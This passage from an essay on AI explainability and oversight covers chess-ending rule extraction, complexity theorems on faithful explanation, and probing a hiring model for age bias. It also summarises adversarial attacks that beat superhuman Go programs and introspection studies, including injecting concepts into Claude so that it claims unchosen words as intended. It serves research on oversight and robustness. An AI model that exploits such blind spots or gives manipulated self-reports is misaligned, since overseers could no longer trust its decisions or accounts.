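So people supplied most of the concepts, and the machine helped them fill in the details and find their mistakes. Michie described the work as a collaboration between a chess master, a programmer and a machine. The collaboration still produced a fuller explanation than masters had managed alone. But the program's explanations only justify the grandmasters' verdicts and may not describe how grandmasters reach them, since grandmasters may use quite different patterns.

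*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes an attempt to have machines invent the concepts too. A user gave a program called CIGOL two illegal positions in which the kings stood on touching squares. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a relation that linked 4 to 5 and 5 to 6, and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". This is a step towards automating the outline, though the concept is elementary and a person still had to recognise it.

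A more serious limit is that superarticulacy appeared in an ending that grandmasters already judged almost perfectly. Michie and Hayes-Michie also wanted to explain endings beyond human experts, such as king and two bishops against king and queen. They asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of the longest winning lines from a table into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. The table listed the moves, but neither the machine nor the grandmasters supplied a usable explanation. A decade later, Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, were still unsure whether such endings had simple, usable theories.

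Collins and other critics of expert systems argued in the 1980s that expertise is social, so nobody can extract it from one person. The chess ending hardly tests this objection, because the rules of chess settle every verdict and a table can check them all, whereas nobody can list every possible case of a child with a fever. Shapiro wondered how well his method would work where experts' verdicts were speculative. It did work outside games. Michie reports that Westinghouse used it to automate control of a nuclear fuel plant and saved more than $10 million a year. But engineers could measure the plant's yield, and a better yield is not evidence that anyone understood why the program made its decisions.

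### What carries over to neural networks

Shapiro's printouts were faithful because people had named every step the program took. A neural network has no such named steps, so nothing guarantees that an explanation of its behaviour is faithful.

Structured induction could still, in principle, use a network in Kopec's place, because it needs a source of right answers but not one that can explain them. Shapiro tried something similar with a simpler ending, king and pawn against king, using a table to supply the answers. The rules were correct, but he found them harder to understand than the ones he had developed from experts' examples. The programmers had often patched the definition of a feature to fix a single error when they had a table to check against, whereas working with experts had forced them to keep each feature clear enough for an expert to criticise. People who extract rules from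 a superhuman network will face the same temptation, because adding exceptions is an easy way to make the rules match the network more closely.

Michie's test of whether people can use an explanation also works for any kind of system. His group's work suggests that a system made of rules can still be unreadable. Shapiro's unstructured trees consisted entirely of simple questions about chess positions, without the intermediate concepts, such as "a good delay", that he and his colleagues had chosen because players think in those terms. A neural network may form its own intermediate concepts during training, but nobody chooses them to suit a human reader.

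## Why might superhuman competence not fit into human concepts?

A neural network may form concepts during training that people have no words for, and this risk is greatest when the system outperforms every expert.

### Concepts spread over many units

In a traditional AI program, one symbol stands for one concept. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks with *distributed representation*, where each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, or artificial neurons, and each unit takes part in many patterns. For example, a 1986 network that converted English verbs to the past tense had no unit for "go". Its units stood for details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" was a large pattern of activity over these units.

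Simple arithmetic governs the units exactly, but an analyst can usually work out only roughly how the patterns affect one another. Smolensky therefore hypothesized that a complete, formal and precise description is generally feasible only at the level of units, so anyone who describes the same system in familiar concepts will have to leave things out, be vague or accept some errors. He expected a serious test of the approach to be at least ten years away.

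He was writing about human intuition. He thought physics experts and native speakers rely on networks of this kind, whereas laws and scientific theories have to be in words so that many people can use them and check one another's conclusions. If he was right, this obstacle applies to human experts as well as AI systems, so it can't by itself make the AI systems harder to explain. A description in familiar terms may also be good enough for an overseer, provided its errors are rare and someone knows where they are.

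### Processes with no shortcut

A process can be hard to explain even when its rules are short and well known. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating every day in between, but for some processes there is no faster way to find the result than to run every step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this property *computational irreducibility*. He thinks training typically picks out complicated computations of this sort that happen to give the right answers.

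Wolfram illustrates this with a row of cells, each in one of three colours. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours', so a rule needs only 27 entries. He wanted a rule under which a pattern starting from one coloured cell would last exactly 40 steps. He began with a blank rule, changed one entry at a time at random, and threw out changes that took the pattern's lifetime further from 40. The search repeatedly reached the target with different rules, and he could find no clear mechanism in any of them. He concludes that people may find limited "pockets" they can explain, but should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

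Another of Wolfram's trials makes the conclusion less bleak. The search had to arrange two rules on a grid so that a pattern would last exactly 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, but the random search normally found a messier one that met the target just as well. A trained system can evidently be baffling even when its task has a solution that people can understand. However, these are toy systems, and nobody has shown that language models have simple equivalents that training failed to find.

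### What cannot be explained and what cannot be followed

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems will be *unexplainable*, meaning that no explanation of them is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Others will be *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. These definitions overlap heavily, but his examples distinguish the explanations a system can give from those a listener can understand.

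Yampolskiy illustrates the first limit with a system that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant and refuses the loan. A list of all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be useless to the applicant. If the system names only the two most important facts, he says, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the two alone might have led to a different decision.

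Whether the other facts could have changed the decision depends on the applicant. Suppose the system adds up points for 100 facts and approves anyone who scores above zero. If two facts cost this applicant 50 points and the other 98 together could add at most 30, the two facts decide the outcome, and an explanation that mentions only them is exactly right about why this applicant failed. If the other facts could have added 60 points, the same explanation would be misleading. In a neural network the contributions don't simply add up, so an investigator would have to do more work to find out which situation applies.

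Yampolskiy illustrates the second limit with a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves that the move was right, but proofs can be any length, and some will be too long or complicated for anyone to follow. He compares the system to an adult whose five-year-old asks where babies come from. The adult can simplify or give a technical answer that the child won't understand. He also points out that people could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which they could read but not understand.

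He uses a counting argument about compression to show that unexplainable decisions must exist, and later authors have made that argument more precise. He also says that people are "black boxes" and that the limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence.

### How strong is Cheng's argument?

Cheng's proof that no readable rules can completely describe a language model assumes that a complete set of human-readable rules would be an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But "human-readable" is ambiguous. If it means any rules in if-then form, Yampolskiy's enormous tree is a complete set. Smolensky likewise points out that ordinary computer programs simulate networks, using symbols that stand for activations and weights rather than concepts. A rule in such a program might read "if unit 4,012 is above 0.3, add 0.07 to unit 9,118". A complete set of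 these rules would do exactly what the model does, so it could not be weaker.

If "human-readable" instead means that a person could understand the rules, Cheng's only evidence is that past expert systems failed. That is weak evidence about much larger rule sets, or about rule sets that people find with a machine's help, as Shapiro did for his chess ending.

Cheng's proof also doesn't establish his claim that the valuable part of a language model's ability and the unexplainable part are "the same part". Even if no readable rule set captures everything the model can do, an incomplete one could still capture a good deal of what the expert systems of the 1980s missed.

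Cheng's second argument doesn't depend on history. The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, describes a butcher called Cook Ding who carves oxen with perfect ease. Cheng points out that the best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut and therefore on the wrist's previous angle. He argues that words and rules are discrete, so no number of them can capture quantities that vary smoothly and all depend on one another.

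But people have written down laws for systems like this. In Newton's theory every planet pulls on every other planet at every moment, and the law of gravitation fits on one line, even though its consequences can be very hard to work out. Neural networks also don't seem to need perfectly smooth quantities. Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to a limited set of levels, and it still worked. So the smoothness of the quantities doesn't show that nobody could write a usable manual for Cook Ding's apprentice, though Cheng may be right that nobody could.

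He also rules out getting the explanation from a machine. He says a language model can't fully explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself, and a larger system that explained it would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own complete code. The regress is also avoidable, because an overseer can test an explanation by checking its predictions, as Mayne and colleagues did, without knowing how its author came up with it.

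### Counting the short descriptions

The mathematical versions of the argument replace "readable" with "short", which is easier to define. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data, or of a function, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The choice of programming language changes the figure by no more than a fixed amount. Nobody can compute it in general, but mathematicians can prove things about it by counting.

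Imagine a clinic that records 20 yes-or-no signs for each patient. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of signs, so a table that gives a yes-or-no verdict for each has $n = 1{,}048{,}576$ bits. The number of possible tables is $2^n$. How many of them have a description at least $k$ bits shorter than the table itself? The number of programs with at most $n-k$ bits is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k} = 2^{n-k+1} - 1$$

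and each program can produce at most one table. The share of tables with such a description is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^{n-k+1} - 1}{2^n} < 2^{1-k}$$

For $k = 10$ this is less than one table in 512, and for $k = 20$ less than one in 524,288. If someone filled in the table by tossing a coin, almost certainly no description of it would be even 20 bits shorter than the table itself, which has more than a million bits. Twenty bits is about three letters of text.

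In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove that if an explanation is simpler than an AI system by more than a small constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. Rao calls this the Complexity Gap Theorem. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's short program would also compute the system's answers. The system would then be as simple as the explanation, up to that constant, which contradicts the premise.

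The theorem is correct, but it is close to a restatement of the definition. "At least one input" could mean one patient in a million, or a combination of signs that no patient ever has. Rao distinguishes an explanation's worst error from its average error. With yes-or-no verdicts, one mistake makes the worst error as large as it can be, even if the average error is tiny. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. This is less of a concern for a regulator who cares about average error than for one who needs a guarantee for every case.

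It is also unclear how complex real systems are. The size of the weights file sets an upper limit, which Suzuki and Wang compare with how much a person can read. A small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English at normal speed day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the file would take about 14 years. A much shorter program might do the same job, but nobody knows whether one exists.

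Approximate explanations could be very long too. One general way to describe a smoothly varying system is to divide each input into ranges and give one answer for every combination of ranges. With ten ranges per input, two inputs need 100 answers and a hundred inputs need $10^{100}$. Rao takes this exponential growth as a reason why systems with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the growth comes from using a lookup table, which uses no regularity in the system beyond its smoothness. If the system's output is a weighted sum of its hundred inputs, about a hundred numbers describe it completely.

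### Performance, length and the difficulty of the task

Suzuki and Wang's theorem includes the model's performance, which they measure by *perplexity*. For a single question, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave to the right output, so better models have lower perplexity. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits.

They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ the right output, $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$, and $\ell$ the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with $x$. Then, measuring everything in bits,

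$$\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(y \mid x)} + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the question. If the right outputs are complex, either the model performs badly or the explanation is long.

The reasoning is similar to Rao's. Anyone who has the explanation can work out which outputs the model gives high probability and assign them short codes, much as Morse code has short signals for common letters. The explanation and the code for $y$ together form a recipe for producing $y$, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest recipe. Averaging over many questions gives the same inequality for a whole environment. Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both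 interpretable to people and completely faithful.

For a single question, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. One recipe for any output is to write it out, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much greater than the length of the output. Suppose the right output is a mathematical proof whose shortest recipe is 10,000 bits long, and the logarithm of the model's perplexity is 500 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must have about 9,470 bits, or 1,350 characters of plain text, which is well under a page.

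### What the theorem implies for a single verdict

When the output is just "yes" or "no", as with a diagnostic system that classifies a child as seriously ill or not, a program that prints it is only a few characters long, however hard the question was to answer. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most a constant, so the theorem places no meaningful limit on how short the explanation can be.

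This offers limited encouragement, because an explanation can be completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense and still be worthless. The explanation "For this child, the system always answers yes" lets anyone calculate the exact probability of each output, but it gives a parent no justification for the answer and no account of how the system reached it. The theorem leaves open whether a single verdict has a good explanation.

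There are two ways to make the theorem a meaningful constraint again. The first, which Suzuki and Wang mention, is to count the system's internal numbers as part of its output, so that the explanation has to reproduce them too. The second is to treat all the clinic's possible patients as a single question. The answer is then a list of more than a million verdicts, and if the list has no regularities, an explanation that lets someone recover it reliably must have about a million bits. Both require a much more complete description than a parent or doctor usually needs.

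Suzuki and Wang advise designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. This assumption is sound if it means that every explanation will leave something out, but not if it means that every explanation will be false. They recommend explaining only the parts that matter for a given use, and leave the limits of partly faithful explanations to future work. Rao proves one reassuring result, that an explanation restricted to cases near a particular input never has to be more complex than an equally accurate one for all inputs.

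### Why people might still be easier to explain

The theorems apply to people as well as computers. A doctor who sees a child and reaches a verdict also turns inputs into outputs, and if the pattern of those verdicts is complex, no short description will match all of it. By Cheng's own figures, the brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, many more connections than a modern language model has weights. Raw counts are a poor measure of complexity, but they hardly suggest that a complete description of the machine would be longer than one of the brain. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on who is reading the description, so the theorems alone give no reason to think that explanations get worse as an overseer falls further behind the AI.

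An argument that AI competence is *less* articulable has to identify a difference between AI systems and people. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer one in *Why We Care About Understanding*. People constantly need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, but they can seldom watch someone long enough to be sure, so they ask for explanations. An expert who can state a few clear principles earns trust quickly and can teach others, which gives people a reason to organise what they know into simple principles. Limited memory gives them another reason, because they can't work with a theory that is too big to remember.

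A system trained only to predict accurately has no such reason to keep things simple. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call *opaque understanding*, which is highly predictive but too complex for anyone to communicate. They think many of today's neural networks have this kind of understanding.

This seems the best argument on the pessimistic side, because it compares people with machines directly. But the social pressure on human experts to explain themselves is not very effective. The surgeons whom Sullivan and colleagues filmed left out most of their decisions even while teaching. Queloz and Beckmann accept that some understanding stays tacit and claim only that people are under pressure to make it explicit. Language models learn from text that people wrote to explain things to one another, and their developers train them to answer questions clearly. This training may give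 a model human concepts to start from, but it affects what the model writes more directly than how it computes. A system that learns a game only by playing against itself gets neither kind of training.

### Competence needs compression

Queloz and Beckmann also give the main reason for optimism. If the verdicts in the clinic's table came from coin tosses, studying half of the patients would teach someone nothing about the other half. So a system that reliably judges patients it has never seen must have found some regularity, and any regularity makes a shorter description possible. A table that a system can learn from examples is therefore compressible, even though nearly all tables are not.

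Their own example is the weather. Someone who reports every hour whether it is raining sends 24 symbols a day. If both parties know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, the sender can give the hour when the front arrives and then any exceptions. In general, a model $M$ compresses data $D$ if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is length in bits. $L(M)$ is the cost of writing down the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the cost of writing down whatever the model fails to predict. Kepler's three laws compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations in this way, and Newton's laws then covered moons, comets and tides as well.

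Three things stand between compression and an explanation that people can use. The first is size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten words each, so a model of 56 billion bits is fantastically small compared with a table of its answers. It would still take 14 years to read. Queloz and Beckmann describe learners as trying to minimise

$$L(D \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

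where $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity counts compared with accuracy. People need models simple enough to remember and teach, so their $\lambda$ is high. A developer who cares only about accuracy can set it low, and then the system may use any number of small regularities that each improve its predictions slightly.

Second, a model may learn the wrong regularities. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring words, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann think it is similarly unclear whether language models have picked up the structure of the world, the structure of language or merely which words tend to occur together.

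A short description can also be harder to use than a long one. For someone judging Shapiro's ending, for example, the bare rules of chess are harder to use than a longer description. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and all their other connectives with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). This taught them something about logic, but it makes ordinary reasoning harder to follow. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and these cases show why it isn't sufficient.

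### Do different learners find the same concepts?

If some ways of dividing the world into concepts compress it much better than others, people and machines may end up with the same concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He expects many kinds of mind to settle on the same high-level concepts, because these summarise what matters about a thing from a distance. For example, someone planning a walk needs to know that there is a tree ahead, but almost nothing about its individual leaves.

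In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared which items different networks represent as similar and found that better language models agreed more closely with networks trained on images, though the agreement was far from complete. In 2025, researchers at Cornell translated one model's numerical encodings of text into another's without having any text encoded by both.

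Other evidence suggests that systems can do the same task without converging on the same internal organisation. Wolfram's searches repeatedly found rules that reached the same target but seemed to have nothing in common. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that drew the same picture. People had bred some on a website by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and ordinary training had produced the others. Changing one number in a bred network could alter something meaningful, such as opening a skull's mouth, while the trained networks had no such tidy organisation. Both sets of experiments used very small systems with narrow tasks. Convergence is more plausible in large networks that must handle many tasks, because fewer ways of organising information will suit them all.

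Networks could also all converge on a concept that humans have never formed, and a superhuman system's advantage might lie in such concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis would then offer some hope that people could learn them, since a concept that summarises the world well should be useful to humans too.

Developers could train systems to keep their computations simple, or to make only decisions that the systems can explain. Yampolskiy argues against the second option, because a system that chooses an explainable decision over its best one performs worse and may be less safe. The size of the performance loss depends on whether the task has a simple solution that ordinary training misses. Wolfram's 50-step task had one, and choosing it would not have reduced performance.

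## What can be learned by questioning an AI system without limit?

An overseer who can't understand an AI system's concepts can still give it cases and see what it decides. This is slow with a human expert. A recruiter, for example, would need about five months to review 10,000 applications at five minutes each. An AI system is stored as a file, so anyone who has the file can restore the system to the state it was in when it made a decision, make a hundred copies and give each copy a slightly different version of the case.

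This works only if someone has kept the right version of the system, along with the instructions and documents it was using at the time. Because chance affects a language model's output, an investigator also has to run each version of a case many times to learn how often the model gives each answer.

### Measuring the weight of one factor

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applicants. An investigator submits an application from a 35-year-old with five years' experience 1,000 times, and the model recommends an interview 700 times. She then changes only the age, to 55, and submits it another 1,000 times, and the model recommends an interview 600 times. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so the model is almost certainly responding to age.

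To compare age with other factors she needs a common scale. Percentages are a poor one, because the same push moves a borderline applicant much further than a near-certain one. Statisticians therefore usually work with the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the weight of each year of age is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}}{20} \approx -0.022$$

She then puts the age back to 35, raises the experience from five years to six, and gets 750 interviews in 1,000 runs. The weight of a year's experience is $\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.25$. Being 20 years older therefore lowered this applicant's odds of an interview about as much as having a year and nine months less experience would. If the model cites only experience to explain its recommendations, she knows that it has left out age, and roughly how much age counted.

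The result comes from one application, and the weight of one factor can depend on the others, as it did for Slovic's stockbrokers. So she repeats the test on 10,000 different applications, running each often enough at both ages to find the model's usual answer. Suppose that raising the age turns 400 interviews into rejections and 100 rejections into interviews. The interview rate falls by only three percentage points, but she can now look for what the 400 have in common. If nearly all of them are for sales jobs, she can change the job and see whether the effect disappears.

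She can't always change one detail at a time. If the application gives a graduation date that fits a 35-year-old, changing only the stated age creates a contradiction, and the model may react to the contradiction instead of the age. If she also changes the date, she has changed two details.

### Are algorithms easier to examine for discrimination?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that tests like these could make discrimination easier to prove. American law forbids discrimination, but a court often can't find out why an employer rejected someone, because the employer may lie or may not know. An algorithm is also opaque, because nobody can work out what it will do by reading the code. But an investigator can change one feature of the applicant, run the algorithm again, and see how the decision differs.

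Researchers do run such experiments on humans, by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, so Kleinberg and colleagues go a little too far when they call them impossible. These experiments can reveal discrimination across many employers, but they seldom show whether a particular manager rejected a particular person because of her age.

Their argument also covers how people build the system. They distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, which builds the screener from past records to predict some outcome. Suppose a firm uses the trainer to predict which salespeople will bring in the most revenue, and its managers have always given women the poorer territories. The screener may then score women lower even if its data don't include applicants' sex. An investigator with the records can see which outcome the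 firm chose, train a new screener to predict a different one, and check whether the gap narrows, but can't run the same test on a manager because nobody can retrain a person from scratch with a different goal.

All this depends on access. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store the training data and every part of the algorithm for inspection, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. But they were writing about programs built to make one kind of prediction. A language model that reads job applications has learned from an enormous amount of text, and retraining it to test one idea would usually cost far too much. So their point about changing an applicant's details applies much better to language models than their point about changing the training.

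Even a perfect experiment measures only an effect. The investigator knows that age lowers the model's recommendations, but not whether the model learned a stereotype about older workers or learned that older recruits tended to leave sooner. Her thousands of results resemble Thompson's chess table, which contained the right moves but none of the ideas behind them. She also found the effect only because she thought to test for age.

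### The cases nobody tries

If an AI system makes no serious errors in 10,000 randomly chosen cases, an overseer can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000. But this holds only for cases like the ones tested, and only if nobody is looking for cases that cause errors.

Testing an AI system on every possible input is infeasible. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. It has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and a computer that had checked a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{26}$. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then looks ahead. When it examines about 4,000 positions before each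 move, it plays much better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see what it would do in any position. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first adversary won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked this trick and trained again, the new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring because KataGo did not defend it in time.

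This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other superhuman programs that lose to the same strategy, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

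Questioning without limit exposed KataGo's blind spot, but only when another program chose the questions. None of KataGo's games against itself had exposed it. Once the adversary had found the trick, people could explain it far better than anyone can explain KataGo's strength. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with it unaided, and they can easily tell a novice how to defend against it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

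KataGo's developer started some of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further and raised its win rate to 92%. The developer added more examples, but a new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a lower but still superhuman setting.

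They then tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the last adversary at 65,536 positions a move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for that KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions a move. They also trained a professional-level program with a different kind of neural network, and the ring attack beat that too.

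Looking further ahead does help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. But the repairs did not generalize. Each repaired program failed against some new variation of the attack, with rings of other shapes and sizes and different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues considered these changes subtle and thought they barely affected how hard the attack was for a person to stop. An overseer who retested a repaired program only on the positions it used to get wrong would have passed it.

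Few decisions involve an opponent who searches hard for an AI system's mistakes. Sick children don't choose their symptoms to fool a diagnostic system, so random testing is a better guide to the reliability of a hospital's system than of one that approves loans, where fraudsters can keep trying until something works.

### Can a model predict itself?

Asking a language model what it relies on would be much easier than finding out by experiment, and its answer might include a factor that nobody had thought to vary. The answer would be most valuable if the model had *privileged access*, which is information about itself that an outsider could not get by watching its behaviour. Nisbett and Bellows tested people for something like this by comparing their explanations with strangers' guesses. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison between language models in *Looking Inward*.

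Researchers asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its response if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The researchers then ran the model on the original request to check the prediction. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of request.

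Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o were each better at predicting their own behaviour than the other model was. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy about itself. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

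Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. That would be real privileged access, but it would not give the model any insight into why it was going to write "Fuji". This mechanism would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. An overseer can find out what a model would write by running it.

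The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", a question that overseers might care about more. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Later work has found other gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical match their own internal probabilities no better than they match other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar failure when models had to say how much randomness was used to choose their words.

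### Reporting decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about the causes of their decisions, using much the same method as the studies of stockbrokers. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 characters, such as which flat Macbeth would buy. Each character's choices depended on five factors, which the researchers had weighted at random. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

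The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights they were using from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each factor. The models could not have guessed the answer from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training on choices, the correlations for the same models were 0.10 and −0.01.

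Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These figures approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, although the people reported on nine attributes and the models on five. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves almost half of the variation in the actual weights unexplained.

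Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models to describe his tastes. Whether a model is introspecting matters when nobody can check its report, because a model that had only learned a description could keep giving it after its behaviour changed.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models. Only a model with 32 billion weights reported the random preferences accurately. As its training on the choices continued, the accuracy of its reports rose to 0.83 on a different measure, although the researchers never trained it to report anything. This suggests that larger models may become better at describing their own preferences, but it provides little evidence about decisions that don't come down to weighing five listed factors.

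### Training models to describe their own activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain patterns in their own activations. If a pattern appears when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". To score a description, another program used it to predict how strongly the pattern would respond to each word in a text. The researchers then correlated the predictions with the real responses.

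Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own activations had a correlation of about 0.50. The correlation was 0.34 when a related model almost nine times larger described those activations, and 0.21 for a model of similar size from a different family. Llama-3.1-8B was also better than other models at predicting what would happen if the researchers altered its activations or deleted part of a question, such as a hint.

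That looks like privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model from the same family, scored 0.49 on the first task. Part of the advantage seems to come from a shared activation format. The larger model needed a conversion step to use the smaller one's activations, and training that step in advance raised its score from 0.13 to 0.34. A closely related model may therefore be able to report on a model nearly as well as the model itself can, which would help an overseer who did not trust the model's own reports.

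Li and colleagues used existing interpretability tools to generate the correct answers for training, so any systematic mistakes in those tools could carry over into the explanations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a second, less obvious problem. Models trained only to give correct reports could learn to do so without using the internal state they were reporting on. The researchers fixed this by altering the internal state during training, so that the correct report changed with it.

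Other results are mixed. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models' behaviour drifted as they learned to explain it, and their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the out-of-date answers used to train them. But *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models struggled to mention factors in their explanations even after correctly identifying them as influential, a problem similar to that of the surgeons who taught colonoscopy.

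### Noticing an inserted concept

If researchers put something into a model's activations themselves, they know what an accurate report should contain. Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it noticed one.

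At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials across 50 different words. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the details they add, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

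Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model evidently used a record of its earlier processing, but anyone who could alter that record could make it say it had intended a word it never chose.

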